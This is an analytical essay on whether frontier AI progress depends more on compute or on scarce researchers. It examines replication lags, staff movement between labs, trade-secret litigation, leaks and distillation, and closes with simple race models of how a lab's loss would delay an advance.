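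In its note on bottlenecks, Forethought argues that compute constrains AI progress less than figures from other industries suggest. Epoch AI had used an estimate of the substitution parameter ρ from American factories, about −0.4, which caps the pace of progress at roughly six times today's. Forethought replies that research depends on experiments, and that each gain in efficiency lets a lab run more of them on the same chips. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments close to that size than it could ten years ago. Progress has not slowed over that period, which is evidence against the objection that only near-full-size experiments are informative. Forethought's rough judgement is that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

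Its evidence includes a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median estimate was a factor of six. With ρ at −0.5, adding researchers can't speed up progress by more than a factor of four, however many are added. The survey is weak evidence, since it consists of eight people's guesses about their own profession, and they may overrate brilliance. But the CES function includes only the amount of labour, not its quality, and if they are even half right, a lab that can't get more chips still has a lot to gain from better people.

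### Ideas that need large runs

Some ideas work only at a large scale, so a lab without enough chips can't tell whether they are any good. This complicates the inference, which depends on ideas and compute being separate. One interviewed researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which helps models like GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate the point with mixture of experts, which might be worth 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times the compute in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

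Epoch AI describes an experiment that measured such an effect by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of 10²³ FLOP, but if the trend continued up to that scale, the total gain from a modern design would be more than 20,000-fold.

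Most of that 20,000-fold gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both became public, and other labs adopted them. So a lab today gets more from spending heavily on known methods than from most new techniques, as people who stress compute would expect. But if two ideas account for most of the gain, ideas of that quality are rare.

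Much of the rest may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a publicly known training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of them. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of R1's compute, so the proportions could be different for frontier models. But if they are similar, much of the progress that seemed to come from clever algorithms came from collecting, filtering and rewriting text. That work takes skilled labour, but not the kind people mean when they say progress depends on a few hundred geniuses.

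### R1 on a tenth of o1's compute

DeepSeek's R1 is hard to reconcile with the view that compute decides everything. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute in post-training. If both figures are right, the relation that Mertens and colleagues found implies a clear gap, such as R1 scoring 50 per cent on a test where o1 scores 69. But R1 was only two points behind o1 on Epoch AI's overall index.

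DeepSeek had the advantage of starting later. It released R1's base model about seven and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Over seven and a half months, that comes to a factor of about four, with a range of 1.5 to 11. Ordinary progress across the field could therefore explain nearly all of the tenfold difference or only a little of it. DeepSeek's own inventions probably explain some of the rest, and the answers from OpenAI's models in its training data may explain some too.

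The 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP figure also covers only the final training run, and labs use most of their compute for experiments. Even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), which can learn from published work, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A lab that copies an advance therefore still has to run experiments to find out what works on its own models.

A tenfold shortage of compute is compatible with a lag of only a few months, even if both labs' researchers are equally good. Suppose that better software makes everyone's compute go ten times as far each year, that it spreads at once, and that each lab's compute also quadruples every year. A follower's effective compute then grows 40-fold a year. If it starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, it needs

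12 × log(10) / log(40) = 7.5 months

to reach the leader's present level. With software progress of twofold a year the answer is 13 months, and with fiftyfold it is five. Zhipu and MiniMax are in about this position. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two of them combined, and the best Chinese models trail by roughly four to nine months. The agreement is partly luck, given how uncertain the inputs are, and in reality software doesn't spread instantly. But it shows that a short lag is no sign that the follower has enough compute.

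Epoch AI concludes that compute is the most important factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that cleverness probably can't make up for having a tenth as much. It adds that most notable inventions, including modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. That could be because inventors need chips, or because they go to work where the chips and high salaries are.

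### Meta had the chips

Meta used far more compute than DeepSeek but still lagged on reasoning. In 2024 it trained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as Epoch AI's guess for o1 and nearly ten times as much as R1. Yet Meta had not released a model comparable to o1 when R1 came out, and one of its executives said it was still behind on reasoning when it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

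Compute can't have been Meta's binding input then, since DeepSeek did better with far less. Estimates from Mertens and colleagues support this, although the margins of error are wide. They imply that Meta got about 4.8 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, compared with 6.2 times for Google and roughly ten for OpenAI. Of the ten major developers, only DeepSeek ranked lower, and it soon became famous for efficiency, so the ranking is weak evidence. xAI may be a similar case to Meta, since Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size too.

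Meta then hired an expensive new team, whose first model, Muse Spark, was 4.6 months behind the frontier in April 2026. DeepSeek's and xAI's models of that spring and summer were further behind. Muse Wonder, which Meta calls frontier-class, followed in October. Meta also raised its spending on chips, but money spent in 2026 can hardly have affected a model released that April. The new staff are therefore a likelier explanation than the larger budget for the first part of the recovery, though Meta's spending in 2025 was already huge.

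Even so, the recovery doesn't show that Meta needed those particular people. By April 2026 DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning models had been public for more than a year, and a determined team of ordinary good engineers might have used it to get Meta just as far. Meta may have fallen behind in early 2025 because it hadn't decided to work on reasoning soon enough, a decision it could have made without the expense of hiring a new team.

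### OpenAI's faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures relevant to what has been limiting the richest labs. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors more information about OpenAI's position, but he wanted labs to have a common measure for safety standards.

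In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself was falling by 2 per cent a year and then by 14 per cent.

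Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Some of the pattern could be an artefact, because the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, which may have shifted the scores. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the whole shape of the curve.

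*gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem in early 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research all at once, on chips it already had. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim it is certain. If it is right, one of the best-funded labs in the world had more compute than it knew how to use in pretraining, and its binding input there was know-how for two years.

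If OpenAI's loss started falling faster because of a new idea that everyone soon learned, or help from AI models that every lab had, rivals' losses should have started falling faster too. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December, lets outsiders check this against Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so nobody can say whose models predict better. But a sharp bend at OpenAI and a gentle one at Anthropic is roughly what we'd expect if OpenAI was mostly catching up with what it should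 have achieved earlier, perhaps with some faster progress at both labs as well.

Techkoll reports no matching acceleration in broader measures of ability in early 2026, either in Epoch AI's index or in METR's own. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that progress in this can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. Kaplan similarly says that reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models with almost no change in loss.

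Epoch AI's index does show earlier accelerations. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reaching Anthropic about a year later. Anthropic had been selling a reasoning model since February 2025, so it knew the basic method for most of that year. It may have lacked the chips to use the method on a large scale, or it may have needed time to learn how, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

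## How knowledge travels between labs

A lab that matches a rival within months may have worked out the method itself, as Premise 3 assumes, or learned it from the rival. Labs get hold of one another's people, unpublished knowledge and model outputs more often than the argument from fast replication allows for.

### Staff who change employer

Researchers who move to a rival lab have to leave their files behind, but they remember which settings worked and which expensive experiments failed. Knowing about the failures can be more useful, because labs seldom publish them and the new employer can avoid repeating them. Researchers may also know about models that their old employer hasn't released yet, so the new employer can start work before the release date, which is when outsiders start measuring the lag.

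Frontier labs often hire each other's staff. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company, of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 per cent joined one of three direct competitors, with 25 per cent going to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

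| Lab | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Minimum share who joined within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 21% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | – |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the growth rates. If a lab's staff grows by a fraction g in a year, at least g / (1 + g) of its staff at the end of the year are new, and more if it also replaced people who left. For Anthropic that is 1.52 / 2.52, or 60 per cent, so most of its staff were working somewhere else a year earlier, though many of the newcomers came from universities or ordinary technology companies. Zeki's counts rely on public information and may miss people.

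Even with modest turnover, many researchers change labs within a typical release lag. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and loses 12 per cent of them a year, or ten a month. If a quarter of the leavers go to the same rival, that rival gains about ten researchers in four months.

Staff moves between two labs can be very lopsided. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse (Fortune, 2025). For DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 per cent and OpenAI 67 per cent.

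Some researchers who change labs are the kind people have in mind when they argue that talent is scarce. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, left Google for OpenAI. Within a day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two more AlphaFold researchers followed him. Zeki counts 13 of the 29 named AlphaFold 2 authors as having left DeepMind. Others return to labs they had left. Axios reported that Lilian Weng was leaving Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI, and that she was the start-up's fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

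Economists have some evidence that new staff bring usable knowledge with them. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tracked AI workers moving between more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. After accounting for each company's own capital and labour, they found that its productivity rose with the AI investments of the companies it hired AI workers from. This effect was two to three times as large as the equivalent for ordinary information technology, but it appeared only when the workers came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experimentation. Frontier labs probably fit that description better than most companies, though the study covers business productivity in general and doesn't measure how quickly a lab learns to train a reasoning model.

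A longer record suggests that the leading employers of AI workers change quite often. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, mapped the network of moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of companies by hiring took 56 per cent of the AI workers who changed companies in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022. Yet only 73 per cent of the American companies that were central to this network in one year were still central the next, compared with 91 per cent in the network of other workers. A company counted as central if it drew people from other central companies. The data include employers such as Walmart and JPMorgan Chase and stop just as ChatGPT appeared, so they describe the wider market that frontier labs recruit from rather than the labs themselves.

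If the people who made an advance carried it to a second lab, the same few people would have produced both results, so fast replication would show that talent is mobile but not that it is plentiful. Staff moves also undermine Premise 2, because a lab that has hired some of these people is no longer working without them.

DeepSeek is the main exception. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, usually a university or a company other than OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had come back from overseas. Researchers moving from OpenAI therefore explain little of R1, and any help DeepSeek got must have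 come mostly by other routes.

### California's ban on non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements since 1872, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Apple is suing OpenAI over trade secrets, and its complaints include OpenAI's hiring of hundreds of Apple employees. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, pointed out in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that such hiring is not illegal in California. Employees can still break the law by taking confidential documents with them.

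The best-known test of whether the ban increases job-hopping is a 2006 study by Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer. Using monthly survey data, they found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40 per cent more often than the average for the computer clusters they studied. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often, so the cause was probably statewide and not just the Valley's culture. But Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than people in other states, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

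Michigan provides a cleaner comparison because it repealed its own ban on non-competes apparently by accident, as part of a wider change to its competition law in 1985. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that, after the repeal, the rate at which Michigan inventors changed employers fell by about 8 per cent relative to the rate in other states that did not enforce non-competes. The drop was larger for inventors with narrow technical specialities, as many AI researchers have.

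DeepMind's London staff are less free to change labs. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some of them had non-competes lasting up to a year. That is longer than most of the release lags in this debate, so by the time a researcher has waited a year to join a rival, the rival may already have learned what they know from elsewhere. If everyone in San Francisco had also been bound by non-competes, the gaps between American labs might have been longer, and it would be easier to tell how much the labs matched each other's advances independently. This is a guess, because no lab has been through a change in non-compete law like Michigan's.

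### Trade-secret suits

Employers in California can still sue over trade secrets. Lawyers see AI companies doing so more often because they have few other legal protections for their technology, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. The suit most relevant to Premise 3 is the one Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, filed against OpenAI in September 2025. xAI alleged that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code.

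Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) quotes her as writing that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI induced the employees to steal anything, or that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked there.

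The second version of the complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer, and a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, released in July 2025. It also alleged that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training techniques that Li understood, and knew its next ChatGPT update could not compete on complex reasoning. Judge Lin dismissed this version for good in June 2026. She held that asking candidates about their past work is routine and doesn't imply that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

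If xAI had been right, knowledge would have flowed from a follower to the company that released the first reasoning model. That could happen, since a lab can lead in general and still be behind on a particular technique. But Lin ruled on whether xAI had alleged enough, so her decision is weak evidence about what OpenAI learned. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a blog post by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, notes that the court never reached the question of how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used a stolen secret. Outsiders who want to check Premise 3 have the same difficulty, because they can't tell from a finished model's parameters who thought of the method that produced them.

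Apple's suit against OpenAI concerns consumer devices, not language models, but it suggests what job interviews can reveal. Apple alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief used Apple's internal code names to draw information out of candidates and asked them to bring design files and prototypes, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI countersued in November 2026. It says Apple learned OpenAI's plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that Apple denies OpenAI's claims and says OpenAI has been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information.

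### Hires that came before a match

Showing that a hire brought a method to a lab is much harder than finding a hire that came before a matching advance. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024, and John Schulman followed in August. They were two of the ten people who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's 2023 paper on training models to reason. OpenAI released o1-preview that September, and Anthropic released its own reasoning model the following February. Both men knew OpenAI's earlier research on reasoning, and they may have known something about o1. But they said they had moved to work on AI safety, and neither was among the 21 people whom OpenAI listed as o1's foundational contributors.

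In the summer of 2025, Meta hired Trapit Bansal, Hongyu Ren and Shengjia Zhao, who were all on that list, from OpenAI. Zhao became chief scientist of Meta's new lab, which released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. DeepSeek had already published its recipe when they arrived, so they probably brought practical experience, which may have saved Meta many failed runs. If this had all happened a year earlier, it would be strong evidence that the researchers brought the method with them.

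Google rehired Shazeer four months before its first reasoning model. He came from his own company, Character.AI, not from OpenAI, so he could not have brought the method behind o1. Even if he sped Google up, Premise 3 would still hold, because Google would have found the method without OpenAI's help.

No public case includes both a named person who brought a particular unpublished method to a new employer and evidence that the new employer used it to match the person's previous employer. We would expect this even if such transfers were common, because disclosing one would mean admitting to something both the researcher and the new employer could be sued for.

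### Informal talk

Researchers at different labs also meet at conferences and parties, share flats and keep in touch with former colleagues. A quick remark leaves no record, and even one with little detail can help a rival a lot if it reveals that an approach works at scale or that a lab has given up on one. If discussing past work in job interviews is routine, as Lin held, a lab can also learn from candidates it never hires.

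There is little evidence on how knowledge travels between labs. Epoch AI lists gossip as one possible route, and notes that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area probably benefit most from being close to each other. It also repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If people outside Anthropic could hear that, word of unpublished results does get out.

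If the two-week claim is true, the 165 days before Anthropic released a reasoning model would be a very poor guide to how long the research took. Such speed would also be hard to explain unless Anthropic already had most of what it needed, which it could have got from published papers, its own experiments, recent hires or informal conversation. Two weeks is short enough that at least some of the work had probably begun before the announcement. Informal conversation complicates Premise 3 because nobody can rule it out. A San Francisco lab that matches a neighbour may honestly believe it had the idea first, even if it tried the idea only because of a remark at dinner.

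### Papers, code and open weights

A published method reaches everyone at once, so the only delay is the time a team needs to test it or train a model with it. Shared software shortens that delay. Nvidia published Megatron-LM, its code for training large language models, in September 2019, and later extended it to train much larger ones efficiently. Meta built OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, partly on this code. The Israeli company AI21 Labs and the international project behind the open model BLOOM also built their models partly on it. None of them had to work out from scratch how to divide a model over hundreds of chips, which OpenAI had not explained.

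Hundreds of teams applied the recipe for DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This shows that many people can follow such a recipe, though they could still depend on a much smaller number who can develop one.

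Leading labs also learn from publications. Epoch AI points out that labs with the most chips can copy methods from those with fewer, especially when the smaller labs publish their models. Open publication therefore keeps labs close in capability without necessarily favouring the followers.

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The embargo makes sense only if DeepMind expects that rivals won't learn the same things some other way in the meantime, which is slight evidence that staff moves and talk spread knowledge less efficiently than they seem to. But the embargo may also have encouraged staff to leave, and they take with them some of the knowledge it was meant to protect. Nolan reports that DeepMind lost more staff as it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think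 the rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who want to publish.

### Leaks and theft

A leak can spread capabilities even faster than a hire. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was an older Mistral model that an early customer's employee had leaked. Anyone who downloaded it had its capabilities the same day, though not its training data or method.

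Thieves can also take technical knowledge without taking a model. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read employees' discussions about its technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying files about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with companies in China. Such files could help a rival use its own chips better, but neither case is known to have led to a model that matched OpenAI's or Google's.

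Known cases of theft are a poor guide to how much occurs, because successful theft usually stays secret. A stolen method can explain only how a lab matched the generation of models it came from. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot stayed within months of the American frontier from 2024 to 2026, through several changes of method. To do that by theft, they would have needed new secrets every few months and the skill to use them. Some theft may have happened, but their own ability more plausibly explains most of their progress.

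### Distillation

In its original sense, distillation means training a student model to reproduce the full set of probabilities that a teacher model gives to the next token. The student minimises

L = −Σ p(v) ln q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three candidates probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the student gives each of them one third, L is 1.10. It falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

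Outsiders usually can't train on a model's token probabilities, because a company that sells access to its model typically returns only the tokens the model picked. When labs accuse each other of distillation, they mean training on those written answers. Each answer contains less information than the probabilities would, but a lab can collect millions of answers.

Knowledge can travel between labs very quickly once a model is on sale. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, fine-tuned one of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and the reasoning that Google's Flash Thinking model had written for each. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the AIME maths contest rose from 27 to 50 per cent, a little above o1-preview's.

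DeepSeek published a more thorough test with R1. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
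| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent of its score on the harder AIME. On GPQA, where guessing gets 25 per cent, it got less than a fifth of the way from guessing to R1's level. So distillation transfers skill at familiar kinds of problem much better than broad knowledge. These models also had an unusually good source, because DeepSeek could use R1's complete reasoning, while OpenAI shows its customers only a summary of o1's.

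How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. It reduced the pretraining compute needed by a hundredfold or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. For broader ability, Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3 and OpenAI's "mini" models. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many tokens, though other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's mini models seem to be several times smaller than their teachers, and voters preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time. From this limited evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, but probably not by the tenfold that separates the richest labs from their followers.

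A several-fold saving could still account for much of a short lag. In the earlier example of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower's effective compute grew 40-fold a year and its lag was 7.5 months. If distillation makes its compute go three times as far, the lag becomes

12 × log(10 / 3) / log(40) = 3.9 months

On these assumptions, nearly half of the follower's speed in catching up would come from the leader's own model.

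In January 2025, OpenAI's researchers suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper that September. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so nobody could check. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' replications suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. The replications are good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need the examples, but weaker evidence that it didn't use them, since a lab in a hurry might take an unnecessary shortcut.

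In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and has a commercial interest in the accusation. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At roughly 10,000 tokens each, an estimate by Nathan Lambert, that comes to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distil R1. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Analysts have also tried to detect distillation from the words a model overuses, and some results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give that method, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

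Even if all the accusations are true, distillation can't be the whole explanation. A model generally needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, so the follower still has to build the practice problems and run the training. A lab that only imitates a model will also have trouble overtaking it.

The accusations matter because Chinese labs are the best evidence for Premise 2. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the three companies Anthropic accused, produced some of the fastest matches. A lab that trains on Claude's answers is using the work of Anthropic's researchers without employing them, so its success doesn't show that it could have done the same if those researchers had never built Claude.

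## What a short lag can and cannot show

Premise 1 is that if particular people were indispensable, labs without them would be slow to match their advances. Even a fast and fully independent match supports the conclusion only if the time it took is evidence of how much the first team mattered. A simple model shows when this is the case.

### A race between five teams

Suppose n teams are looking for the same advance. Each succeeds at a constant rate of r per month, and none learns anything from the others. The average wait for the first success is 1/(nr) months. The remaining n − 1 teams then keep going, so the average gap between the first and second finders is 1/((n − 1)r). If one team had never existed, the first success would have taken 1/((n − 1)r) months instead of 1/(nr). Losing a team therefore delays the advance by

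1/((n − 1)r) − 1/(nr) = 1/(n(n − 1)r)

The table assumes that a team working alone would need 24 months on average.

| Teams | Months to first success | Gap to second finder | Delay from losing one team | Delay from losing all but one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 6 | 1.2 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 21.6 |

With five teams, losing one chosen before the winner is known causes an average delay of a fifth of the gap, because the loss matters only if that team would have come first, which happens one time in five. Removing the team that we know won causes a delay of the whole gap, which averages six months. So if the teams are independent, a short gap means that the advance would have come soon without the winner. It is much weaker evidence about the field as a whole. Each team matters less as the number of teams grows, but losing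 nearly all of them always causes a long delay.

The gap also doesn't measure how good the winner was, because it depends only on the teams still searching. Suppose one of the five teams is eight times as fast as the others and would need an average of three months alone. It comes first two times out of three, and when it does, the next team is six months behind on average, just as when all five were equal. But the first success takes an average of two months with the fast team and would take six without it. Merton's genius, who does the work of many ordinary scientists, would produce the same pattern. To spot such a team, we would have to count how often it comes first.

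These delays add up when one advance leads to the next. If a new race starts each time somebody wins, ten advances take 20 months with the fast team and 60 months without it. The field would move at a third of its former pace, even though the usual gap after the fast team's wins was never more than six months. Premise 1 covers only one advance at a time, so it doesn't account for this.

Real teams are neither equal nor independent. Li and colleagues found that some discoveries have far more finders than chance would produce if each worked independently. One reason could be that all the teams were waiting for the same thing, such as a strong enough base model. They would then finish close together, and losing one of them would matter even less than in the table. Teams that learn from the winner also finish soon after it, but in that case losing the winner would matter more than in the table.

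### When the winner shows the way

Suppose the advance is much harder, so that each of the five teams would need ten years alone. The first success comes after two years. The winner's announcement reveals enough that each of the others needs only a year on average, and the first match follows three months later. Without the winner, the other four teams would have taken 30 months to find the advance.

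An observer who sees a three-month lag may conclude that the winner brought the advance forward by three months, when the true figure is 30 months. In general, if disclosure raises the followers' rate from r to s, the true figure is s/r times the observed lag.

That factor seems to vary a lot. The academics who built RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 in seven months, whereas AlQuraishi thought academia would otherwise have needed five or six more years. If he was right, the factor was between eight and ten. For GPT-3 it may have been about one, since DeepMind's seven-month lag was close to Cottier's very uncertain estimate of a six-month delay without OpenAI's papers. But in his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that accelerated similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software.

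An economist at Texas A&M University has modelled the same problem with continuous progress instead of a single discovery. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a follower two sources of progress, its own research and knowledge that spreads from the leader. If G is the gap in capability,

follower's speed = a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. A follower that keeps pace is G/(a + δG) months behind. If the leader suddenly stopped, the follower would need longer than that to draw level, because there is less and less to learn as the gap closes. The time it needs is

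ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Gan takes his main example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It supposes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. This implies that about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader, and that the follower would need about 30 months to cover the same gap using only its own research. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lag raises the leader's contribution to 94 per cent, and an eight-month lag lowers it to 58 per cent. Nobody has measured the catch-up time, so none of these percentages describes an actual pair of labs. But they show that a follower can stay six months behind for years while doing only a small part of the work itself.

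### Finding an advance and matching it

A common objection to the argument from speed is that copying is easier than inventing. Suppose twenty methods look equally promising, only one works, and each takes two months to test. A lab that tries them in random order needs 21 months on average. A rival that uses hints in a blog post to narrow the list to five needs six months on average, and one that knows the answer needs two. The rival's speed therefore isn't evidence that its engineers are as skilled as the inventors, though they may be.

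A defender of the argument can reply that a lab only needs to match its competitors. A company can sell a model as good as theirs without the inventors, so lab-level scarcity is false in that sense. The defender can also point out that followers sometimes take the lead. DeepSeek published GRPO before OpenAI released o1, and three different companies held the top place on Epoch AI's index within a year.

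The reply holds for capability at a given lab, but it doesn't settle who would have made the advance if the inventors had not. A lab can also top an index by training a bigger model with well-known methods, so evidence that several groups can originate methods is more useful here than evidence that they can all reach a given score. Such evidence exists for position interpolation and the variational autoencoder, for example, but mostly for ideas that took few resources to test.

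### Key people at every lab

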